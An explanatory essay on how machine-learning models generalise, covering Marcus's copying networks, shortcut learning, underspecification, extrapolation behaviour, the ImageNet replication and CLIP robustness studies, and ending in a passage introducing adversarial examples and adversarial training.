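# What failures under distribution shift, adversarial inputs and compositional tasks show about how models generalise

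## What does it mean to say that a model only extends patterns?

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct outputs for inputs that were not in its training data. Image classifiers, translation systems and large language models (networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text) all depend on it, because few of the inputs they receive in use are exact copies of training examples. These models generalise very well in some conditions, but they often fail when the data in use differ from the training data, when someone alters an input on purpose to cause an error, or when a task combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way. Many researchers take these failures as signs that the models extend patterns from their training data and do not apply knowledge by rule. Others think the failures show much less. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for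 the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the science writer John Pavlus could not reconcile a report by Apple researchers of "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models with the gold medals that such models had won at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Training and the held-out test

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x and returns a guess at the correct answer y. To build one by supervised learning, engineers collect n inputs with their correct answers and choose a loss function, which puts a cost on each wrong guess. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. What the engineers would like to make small is the risk, meaning the average loss over the whole population of cases. Nobody can compute that, since nobody has the whole population. Training therefore minimises a stand-in, the average loss on the sample, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions,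 and actions* (2021) calls the empirical risk:

R_S(f) = (1/n) × the sum of loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n examples

In a neural network, f depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights on the connections between simple units. The usual training algorithm, backpropagation, repeatedly works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss and moves the weight a little that way. Nothing in this procedure refers to a rule, and any two settings of the weights that do equally well on the examples have the same loss.

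A network could reach a low loss by memorising its examples, so researchers set aside part of the data and score the trained model on it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes this split as the one simple trick the field depends on. The held-out score is a good estimate of the risk if both parts of the data are independent draws from the same source. That source, including how often each kind of example occurs in it, is called the training distribution. Inputs from it are in-distribution, and inputs from a different one are out-of-distribution. The textbook defines generalisation as success on fresh examples from the training distribution only.

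No held-out test, however large, can separate two functions that agree on every input the training distribution produces and disagree elsewhere, because their risks on that distribution are equal. Rare disagreement within the distribution is nearly as hard to catch. If the functions differ on a fraction ε of in-distribution inputs, the probability that a test set of m inputs contains none that tells them apart is (1 − ε)^m. For a disagreement on one input in ten thousand and a test of a thousand inputs, that probability is about 90 per cent. A high held-out score is therefore strong evidence that the model will do well on more data from the same distribution, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned the rule or some other regularity that agrees with the rule on such data.

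### A network that copies even numbers

The standard illustration comes from *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained small networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. They learned the task easily when trained on all 1,024 possible inputs. Marcus then trained the network only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and tested it on odd numbers, which end in 1. It copied the other digits but wrote 0 at the end. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units (those between input and output), the number of layers or the order of the examples did not change the result.

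The four-digit version that Marcus (2020) uses as an illustration in *The Next Decade in AI* shows why the training data could not have prevented this. The training inputs are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, and the correct output for each is the input itself.

| Input | Status | "Copy the input" | "Copy all but the last bit, then write 0" | Typical network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | training example | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
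| 0110 | new, even | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 1100 | new, even | 1100 | 1100 | 1100 |
| 0011 | new, odd | 0011 | 0010 | 0010 |
| 1001 | new, odd | 1001 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 1111 | new, odd | 1111 | 1110 | 1110 |

Both rules have zero loss on the training pairs and get every new even number right. The network would therefore score 100% on a held-out test of even numbers, even though it gets every odd number wrong.

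Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, attributes the network's learning the rule that people do not choose to how backpropagation updates weights. The change to a weight leaving an input unit is proportional to that unit's activation. The last input unit is at 0 in every training example, so the weights leaving it never move from their random starting values. The last output unit has a target of 0 every time, so the weights feeding it shift until it gives 0 whatever the rest of the number is. The update for one output unit does not use the targets of the others, so what the network learns about copying the first digits does not carry over to the last one.

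More training on the same kind of example does not help, and training on a related task may not either. In another run, Marcus first trained the network to copy all numbers, both odd and even, and then to reverse strings using only even numbers. The network still did not extend the reversal to odd numbers.

People asked to complete the series nearly always respond to 1111 with 1111. But Marcus noted that the network's answer is not "wrong" in any absolute sense. No example in the training data ends in 1, and the network's answer continues that pattern.

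### Two hypotheses and three tests

Pattern extrapolation means answering by extending regularities of the training data, whether or not they follow from the rule that makes answers correct. Principled knowledge manipulation means applying a rule or a stored fact wherever it holds, whatever the wording, frequency or combination of the inputs. For testing, both terms are best understood by what they predict, though they sound like descriptions of an inner process. If a model extrapolates patterns, its accuracy should fall as inputs become less like the training examples in the respects it has picked up, even when applying the rule would take exactly the same steps. Its errors should also lean in a particular direction, as 1110 for 1111 does. A model that applies a rule should be just as accurate on unfamiliar inputs, because an operation on a variable works the same way for a value that has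 never occurred before. Both hypotheses predict the same success on in-distribution inputs, so a useful test has to use inputs that are outside the training distribution or very rare within it.

One way is distribution shift, where people use or test a model on data from a different distribution than its training data. The odd numbers are an extreme case. In the 2020 essay, Marcus reproduces a more ordinary one, a school bus lying on its side on a snowy road. Image classifiers that recognise buses in their usual position often fail to recognise this one. The suspected cause is usually a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training but doesn't make it correct.

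Adversarial testing searches deliberately for failures instead of relying on new data to reveal them. The tester looks for a change to the input that makes the model answer wrongly but doesn't alter the right answer. Jia and Liang took a passage about American football from which a model had correctly answered that John Elway was the quarterback aged 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. They added a sentence saying that Jeff Dean wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. With images, the change can be too small for a person to see. Because the tester looks for the worst case, a model can do badly on these tests and still score very well on average.

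Compositional tests present familiar parts in new combinations. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) explain the logic with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans. It has ten names and ten predicates, which yield 100 sentences. A speaker might know what the twenty words mean and how to combine them, or might have memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Either speaker would understand all 100 sentences, so a test that can distinguish them introduces a new name in a single sentence, then asks what a sentence combining that name with another predicate means. Only the speaker who knows how to combine the words can answer. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this kind of ability central to a famous argument against neural networks as models of the mind.

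### The inference from failure

The argument from these tests is that a system that applies a rule succeeds wherever the rule holds, and the model fails in some places where it holds, so the model does not apply the rule. In *Line Goes Up?*, James Fodor (2025; not the Fodor who wrote with Pylyshyn) argues this way about language models, citing all three sorts of generalisation. The evidence includes changes in accuracy of up to 25 percentage points when researchers only reordered the options of multiple-choice questions. Fodor concludes that the models learn superficial heuristics and miss the underlying structure of the problems.

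The conclusion follows from the premises, so any weakness must lie in the premises or in what the conclusion leaves out. There are four places to look.

The data may not determine the rule. Saying that the network fails to follow the rule assumes that the rule is copying, but the even numbers also fit the rule "copy all but the last bit, then write 0", which the network follows quite consistently. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, point out that the problem has no unique solution from the data alone, and that people find one because they see that input and output positions correspond. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) adds that this correspondence is peculiar to the task. When the inputs are pictures of digits and the outputs are digit categories, no single function counts as "the same". The copying failure therefore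 shows a difference between the rules the network tends to learn and the rules people tend to infer. This objection is weaker for language models when their training text states the rule outright, as it does for long multiplication.

A model may also hold a rule and execute it unreliably. The first premise is false of people, who can know how to multiply and still get a long product wrong. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have separated competence, the underlying ability, from performance, how it is used on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, ask for the same separation with language models. In one of their cases, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities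 often gave better results. Answering the explicit question required more than grammar. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives the well-known example of counting letters in "strawberry". A language model receives the word in chunks of several letters, so its mistake is more like a failure of eyesight than one of reasoning.

Fodor anticipates this reply. He argues that people slip because of limited working memory or attention, whereas models fail because they never learned the structure. That may be right, but a failure alone does not show which explanation is correct. The pattern of errors is more informative. Slips should be scattered and become more frequent as the number of steps grows, while errors from a shortcut should match the answers the shortcut would give. Defenders of the models also need evidence, because an appeal to hidden competence could excuse any failure. *Deflating Deflationism*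 reasonably requires the alternative explanation to be better than the explanation that the model lacks the capacity.

Rules and shortcuts may coexist in one network. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks, trained on addition that wraps round like the hours on a clock, in which a general method had already formed while memorised answers were still lowering the test score. Whether such a network applies the rule has no yes-or-no answer, because the general method may determine its output on some inputs but not others. The inference as stated does not allow for this.

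Finally, people may fail in the same way as models. Marcus reports an experiment by Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan in which volunteers pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations. The volunteers adjusted their pointing there, but the adjustment faded quickly with distance, so people too extended the pattern only locally. Testing people and models under unequal conditions can also make them seem to differ when they don't. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people were better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in nested sentences. Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Given a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. A failure that people share can't show that models lack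 something people have, although it doesn't prove that the models have the rule either.

### How much the claim covers

"Neural networks only extend patterns" can be a claim about one trained model, about a training method, or about neural networks in principle, and each needs very different evidence. Tests on a single model can support or undermine the first claim. A claim about a method needs either an argument from the algorithm, like the one about weights that never move, or failures across many networks. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports such failures. In its experiment, 100 networks of each type were trained to reproduce numbers between −5 and 5, then tested on numbers from −20 to 20. Many of these types could in theory represent the function, but the error of every nonlinear type rose steeply outside the training range.

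Marcus gives a counterexample to the broadest version of the claim. A network with one input unit, one output unit and a connection weight of 1 copies any number. He wrote in 1998 that his argument was about "learning, not representation".

Mitchell and colleagues then showed that generalisation can depend heavily on the details of how a network learns. A plain one-layer network learned to copy even five-digit numbers almost perfectly, but had a mean squared error of 0.99 when tested on odd ones. A convolutional network, which applies one small set of weights at every position, had an error of 0.00003. Three other modifications worked about as well. A critic can fairly answer that the designers supplied the generalisation by building in the assumption that all positions are alike, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves call one of their four solutions a "cheap hack". But the assumption is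 modest, and the network still learned to copy from examples rather than being programmed to do it.

How the inputs are encoded also matters. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) studies a task in which doubled letters such as AA are good words and mixed pairs such as AG are bad, and the learner must judge words containing letters left out of training. The paper proves that a broad class of learners, including deep networks trained by backpropagation, cannot extend the rule to those letters when each letter has its own unit. They can partly extend it when the encoding spreads each letter over several units.

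Successes can also leave it unclear how broadly a system generalises. When OpenAI released a set of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objected that the company had disclosed neither the system's architecture nor its training. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of synthetic data and a symbolic proof checker with "no generality whatsoever". The results are evidence of what that system can do, but without those details outsiders cannot tell which training method produced them or how much of the work the network did by itself.

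## Why do models fail when the data change, and does more data cure it?

Data often change without anyone trying to trick the model, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or biologists move a camera trap to another forest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the network could predict the diagnosis fairly well from the hospital alone, without learning much about pneumonia.

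### How a network picks up a shortcut

The metal token is a shortcut, and no held-out test on scans from the same hospitals could have exposed it. Geirhos and colleagues show the same problem with a simple task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the stars were larger. A standard three-layer network classified new images of the same kind easily, but it did no better than guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other corners, because it had learned to go by position.

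The network learned position rather than shape because position was easier for it to learn, and what is easy depends on how engineers build and train the network. A convolutional network, the design that solved the copying task with odd numbers, treats all positions alike and so cannot learn this shortcut. The loss function also matters, because once a simple feature gives nearly the right answer on every training example, the loss is already low and training does little to make the network learn anything else.

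Shortcuts can be subtler than a corner of the picture. Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and a standard network labels a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Animals use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues report that rats once seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, until the experimenters found that the rats were smelling the paint.

Networks that use shortcuts do generalise, sometimes to inputs where they shouldn't. For example, they label abstract patterns of curves and lines as guitars with high confidence. Geirhos and colleagues therefore describe the problem as generalisation in an unintended direction, a description that also fits the network that copied even numbers.

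### When the shortcut is the best prediction

Even a perfect learner would sometimes use shortcuts. Image classifiers often fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and a small calculation shows how this can happen without any error in the learning.

Take a collection of photographs with equal numbers of cows and camels. The shape that a classifier can make out points to the right animal in 90% of the images, because some animals are far away or partly hidden. The background points to the right animal in 95%, since nearly all the cows stand on grass and nearly all the camels on sand. For each kind of animal, suppose the two cues go wrong independently. With equal priors, the odds that an animal is a cow are the product of what each cue contributes. If the shape looks like a cow and the background is sand, they are

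(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 9/19,

which is a probability of 9/28, or about 32%. The four possible cases are:

| Shape looks like | Background | Share of training images | Probability of a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | grass | 43% | 99.4% |
| cow | sand | 7% | 32% |
| camel | grass | 7% | 68% |
| camel | sand | 43% | 0.6% |

The best possible predictor for these data follows the background whenever the background and shape disagree, so it labels the cow-shaped animal on sand a camel. It is right 95% of the time, whereas a classifier that used only shape would be right 90%. A training procedure that works as intended will therefore produce a classifier that relies on the background.

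If both animals move to a place where they stand on grass or sand at random, the predictor that was best in training falls to 50%, while the one that uses shape stays at 90%. More photographs from the original source would not help, because they would only make the estimate of 32% more precise.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure and give a medical example. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors draw around lesions they think are cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, so ignoring the ink would have made the network's predictions worse on the training distribution. But the ink would be missing in the clinic, where the network is supposed to help doctors decide whether a lesion is cancerous.

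This kind of failure is good evidence that the model extrapolates patterns, but it does little to show that the model could not have learned anything better, because using the pattern improved its predictions on the training data. The predictor in the example combines its evidence exactly as probability theory requires, but the frequencies it learned no longer hold. People do better with cows on a beach because they know from other experience that a cow is still a cow when it is not on grass, and the training photographs contained no evidence of this.

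### Equally good models that disagree elsewhere

The calculation holds only if shape doesn't always identify the animal. If it did, a predictor could ignore the background without losing accuracy, and D'Amour and colleagues argue that many perception tasks are like this. Models still fail on these tasks when the data change. They propose that the reason is underspecification, meaning that the same training procedure can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, and the procedure doesn't favour one that will also do well on different data.

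Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how long they stay infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference, not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and when β = 1.2 per day and D = 1 day. These two settings fit the early data equally well, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 1.5% in the second. A program fitting the model to early cases will return one setting or another depending on where its search starts.

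D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes their starting weights and the order of the examples. The team also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They then tested every copy on standard images, artificially damaged images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

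| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies | BiT: mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

Copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on the standard test. On pixelated images, the spread in their scores was more than twenty times as large, and their standard scores did not usefully predict which copy would do best. Two copies disagreed on 16% of the standard images and on 51% of those in ObjectNet.

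How much a model relies on a particular shortcut can also vary from one training run to the next. In another experiment, the team took BERT, an early language model, and produced 100 versions that scored how similar two sentences are. They compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. In some versions the scores closely followed the actual share of women in each profession, with a correlation of up to 0.7, while in others the correlation was only 0.3. Yet all the versions did about equally well on the ordinary test. They also shared an architecture and a kind of training, so neither of these can have fixed how much a version relied on gender.

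This matters for the argument from failure because, if a different random seed can give a model that relies less on a shortcut, one model's failure is weak evidence of what its training method can produce. But underspecification doesn't explain everything in the table. All 50 copies of ResNet-50 did very badly on pixelated images, and on ObjectNet they were almost equally bad. Seeds explain the scatter around the low averages, but the averages themselves must be due to something the copies share, such as cues that were useful in training, a preference built into the architecture, or harder images.

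### Far from the training data

Shortcuts and underspecification explain why a network can learn the wrong feature, but not what it will do when its input is unlike anything it was trained on. In practice, its behaviour on such inputs is quite regular, even though large networks can represent nearly any function.

Most of the theory concerns networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Far enough from the origin along any straight line, the units stop switching on and off, so the network's output changes at a constant rate. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that in two-layer networks, assuming infinite width and very small training steps, the slope at distance t from the origin differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In their experiments,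 the output of ordinary networks became nearly linear almost as soon as the input left the training range, where a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation.

So the output of a ReLU network that has learned x² between −1 and 1 will soon stop curving upwards outside that range. If it continued with the slope of x² at 1, it would give 5 at x = 3, where the correct answer is 9. In the experiments, networks also failed to extend cosines and square roots.

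The networks that Xu and colleagues trained could extend a linear function correctly only if the training data covered every direction from the origin. When some of the inputs were restricted to positive values, or one was held constant, the errors outside the training range became much larger. Xu and colleagues connect this to shortcuts. If camels appear only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing from the data, and the condition for correct extrapolation no longer holds. In this setting, data from the missing directions helps, and more examples from the directions already covered are no substitute for it.

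The other remedy is to build part of the answer into the network. Networks with tanh units, whose response is an S-shaped curve, extrapolated a tanh function well but not other functions. Xu and colleagues also built the step of taking a minimum into networks that work on graphs, and these networks found shortest paths in graphs of sizes they had not trained on. Critics can raise the same objection to this remedy as to the convolutional network that learned to copy.

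Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight data sets, including blurred pictures, sketches and product reviews by new users. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs drifted towards a constant close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. For an ordinary classifier, that answer is the frequency of each class in the training data. If a tenth of the training images were trucks, the probability it assigns to trucks drifts towards about 10%.

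Training makes the weights respond strongly to a limited set of directions in the data. An unfamiliar input produces signals that line up less well with those directions, so the signals weaken from layer to layer. Eventually the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues found that the combined effect of these constants is close to the best single answer to give for every input.

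This need not contradict the straight lines that Xu and colleagues found, because the test inputs in the two experiments differed from the training data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the inputs larger and larger along one direction. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images, for example by rotating a digit, without increasing the pixel values.

The drift can be useful. In one test, a network predicted the reward for each action it could take on an image. Naming the right class out of ten earned 1 point, naming a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. A guess made with no information about the image has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining is best. As the researchers added noise, the network abstained more often, although nobody had trained it to abstain on noisy images.

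There are exceptions. Inputs that an attacker has designed to fool the network produce stronger signals, not weaker ones, and push its output away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimates age. The network guessed higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

A system that applies the rule for squaring numbers should keep following the curve beyond the range of its examples, rather than continue in a straight line or drift towards a constant. For networks of these kinds, behaviour far from the data is therefore better evidence of pattern extrapolation than a low score alone, because the errors take the form expected from the mechanism.

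### What a bound on the damage can prove

Learning theory offers a general statement about how much a change in the data can hurt. Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one. Let z stand for a case, meaning an input with its correct answer, and suppose the loss on any case lies between 0 and B. Since risk is average loss, the difference between the model's risks on the two distributions is

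R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = the sum over all z of (Q(z) − P(z)) × loss(z)

Cases that are rarer under Q than under P contribute a negative amount or nothing, so leaving them out can only make the sum larger. In the cases that remain, the loss is at most B. The difference is therefore at most B times the sum of Q(z) − P(z) over the cases that are more common under Q. That sum is the total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q). It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases. This yields

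R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + B × TV(P, Q)

If the distributions are close, the model cannot do much worse on the new one. If they are far apart, the model won't necessarily fail, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the risk, and the actual risk may be well below it.

In the example of the cows and camels, B is 1 if each error counts as 1. The background matched the animal in 95% of training images but matches in only 50% of images from the new place, so the total variation distance is 0.45. The classifier that uses background had an error rate of 5% in training. Its bound in the new place is therefore 50%, which is also its actual error rate there. For the classifier that uses shape, the bound is 55%, but its error rate stays at 10%. The distributions are the same in both cases, and the only difference is in what the classifiers learned.

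The bound is uninformative when the shift is large. If P and Q have no cases in common, as with photographs and pencil sketches, the distance is 1 and the upper limit on the risk is R_P(f) + B. This adds nothing, because the risk can never exceed B. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, call bounds of this type loose because they allow a wide range of results without predicting a particular one. Researchers have derived similar bounds for the reasoning that language models write out, and the same caution applies to them. Experiments are needed to find out whether models actually fail.

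### ImageNet collected a second time

One of the cleanest experiments kept the shift as small as its designers could. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They took pictures uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions. They then tested models from about a decade of research on 10,000 of the new images.

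Every model's accuracy fell, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, dropped from 56.5% to 44%.

Chance cannot explain such a drop, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is about one point. The obvious suspect was overfitting to the old test set. Researchers had been choosing their designs by their scores on the same images for years, and could have ended up with models that suited those images in particular. If so, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of selection. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. Across all the models, the new accuracy followed a straight line:

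new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Because the slope is greater than 1, each point gained on the old test corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The likely cause of the lower scores is therefore a difference between the two sets of images. Recht and colleagues could recover the original scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images. Apparently the two rounds of checking had let through slightly different mixtures of easy and hard images, despite the care taken to match them. According to later work, people are about equally accurate on both sets.

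Miller and colleagues then looked for such lines elsewhere. They trained or collected more than 3,000 models and tested them on pairs of data sets, such as satellite images from different years and photographs from different camera traps. They plotted the accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches the range near 0% and 100%. For the original and new ImageNet, a straight line through 219 models explained 99.6% of the variation. Fits for several other pairs were nearly as close.

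Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the number of training examples moved a model along the line relating its accuracy on the two distributions, but not off it. More data of the same kind therefore raises accuracy on both distributions, and the gap shrinks as accuracy rises, but the model does no better under the shift than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

Older methods lay on the same lines as deep networks. One was nearest neighbours, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images. It extends patterns by design, and nobody would say it has a concept of a ship or a frog. Its position on the line suggests that deep networks lose accuracy in much the same way, although two methods can make the same number of errors for different reasons.

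The linear trend does not always hold. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue slides, using slides from a hospital outside the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. This is another case of underspecification, in a medical task where it could do real harm. Where the trend does hold, it holds across models with very different accuracy, so it doesn't conflict with the scatter that D'Amour and colleagues found among copies with nearly the same accuracy.

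### What made CLIP more robust?

For years almost no technique lifted a model clearly above the ImageNet line. Then OpenAI trained CLIP to match each of 400 million images from the web with its own caption. To classify a picture, users give CLIP short descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and take the best match, so the model needs no further training on the labels.

A more accurate model usually does better under a shift too, so a fair comparison between models has to account for their ordinary accuracy. The standard measure is effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on the shifted test exceeds what the linear trend across models predicts from its accuracy on the ordinary test. A model with 75% on ImageNet should score 1.11 × 75 − 20.2, or about 63%, on the new images of Recht and colleagues. CLIP models lose only about 6 points there, so one with 75% on ImageNet would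 score about 69%, an effective robustness of 6 points. CLIP's gains were much larger on sketches and other artistic renditions.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate their effects in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both ended up close to the usual ImageNet line, so learning from captions made no difference to robustness.

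Fang and colleagues then tried the opposite, web images with almost no language. They trained a network on the pictures alone from 15 million captioned photographs, then fine-tuned it on class labels they got by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet classes. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection, and its effective robustness was similar. The wording of the descriptions did not explain the gains either, nor did CLIP's type of loss function when the training images came from ImageNet. Earlier work had ruled out dataset size alone, because training on random subsets of a collection leaves a model on the same line. That left the training distribution, which they concluded explained almost all of the gains.

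That still leaves two possibilities. Varied images may teach a network features that carry over to new conditions, or the web may contain enough sketches that a test on sketches is no longer outside the training distribution.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second possibility by removing images. They started with LAION, a public collection of captioned images from the web, removed its duplicates and added the ImageNet training images. For each sketch in the test set, they found the most similar ImageNet image, then deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed about 8 million of 201 million images.

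A CLIP model trained without the close matches to the test images scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14%. About 85% of CLIP's advantage therefore remained, so the close matches could not be the main source of it.

A year later, a team with several of the same members reached a much less favourable result in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They removed a whole visual domain. To do this, they labelled thousands of images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They then used these labels to train classifiers to sort the rest of LAION, and kept 57 million images that were almost certainly photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, many of which contained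 images of the wrong kind.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained none. The photographs-only set also lacks ambiguous images, and this might have caused the drop, but swapping in clear renditions was enough to restore the accuracy (last row).

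The two results are compatible, although the paper presents its own as a direct challenge to the 2023 one. The earlier experiment removed images that closely resembled particular test sketches. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed very similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs. The later team ran their classifiers on a pruned collection from the earlier study and found that at least 6.4% of it still consisted of renditions. So CLIP needs to have seen images in the same style as the test images, but it does not need near copies of them. The 2023 paper had warned that other sketches remained and that it did not measure performance on a truly unseen domain. The later result rules out the broader reading that web training had taught CLIP to cope with styles it had never seen.

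None of these experiments tested a vision model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how far this applies to them. On renditions, models trained only on photographs had about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on a random sample, at training sizes from 4 million to 57 million images. The 2024 paper takes this as a sign that larger collections would give the same result. That may be right, but it is also an extrapolation. A high score on sketches from a newer model wouldn't settle the question, because its training images very probably include sketches. A proper test would require training a comparable model without them.

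More data helped when it came from conditions that the old data had left out. The gain on sketches required renditions in the training data. On unusual photographs, however, the model trained only on photographs was as robust as one trained on all of LAION, probably because web photographs already show objects from many angles and against many backgrounds. We would expect this pattern if the models extend regularities from their training data, and it is hard to reconcile with a concept of "dog" that works in any medium. It is also hard to compare the models with people here, since few adults have never seen a drawing. Training on photographs did help the models learn renditions, since the more photographs a model had trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on them.

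## Why can a tiny perturbation change a model's answer?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong, whereas most distribution shifts are accidental. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described such examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and, with changes too small to see, made it label one after another as an ostrich.

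The size of the change does not explain the error. In a test with handwritten digits, random noise that made the digits hardly readable still left about half the model's answers correct. Changes about a sixteenth as large, but chosen to cause errors, left none correct.

Such an error can have different causes, with different implications for what the model knows. The model may never have learned what makes a digit a 3. It may have learned real regularities that people don't notice, which the attacker reverses. Or it may store what it knows in a way that lets unrelated facts interfere with each other. Missing knowledge would support the argument from failure most directly, whereas interference is more like a person who knows how to multiply but makes a slip.

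### The attacker's problem and the defender's

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that gives an image x a chosen wrong label:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = the wrong label, with all pixel values staying in their normal range

The norm ‖r‖ measures the size of the change. Later researchers mostly fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and look for the most damaging change within it:

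maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The changes a budget allows depend on its norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an L2 budget allows a larger change in a few places if the rest of the image stays almost the same.

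Backpropagation can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any total change beyond the allowed limit, and repeats.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, in which θ stands for the network's weights:

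minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside them is the defence, known as adversarial training. It lowers the highest loss near each example, averaged over the examples, rather than the average loss on the examples themselves. For each batch of images, the program attacks the current network, then updates the weights using the altered images and their original labels.

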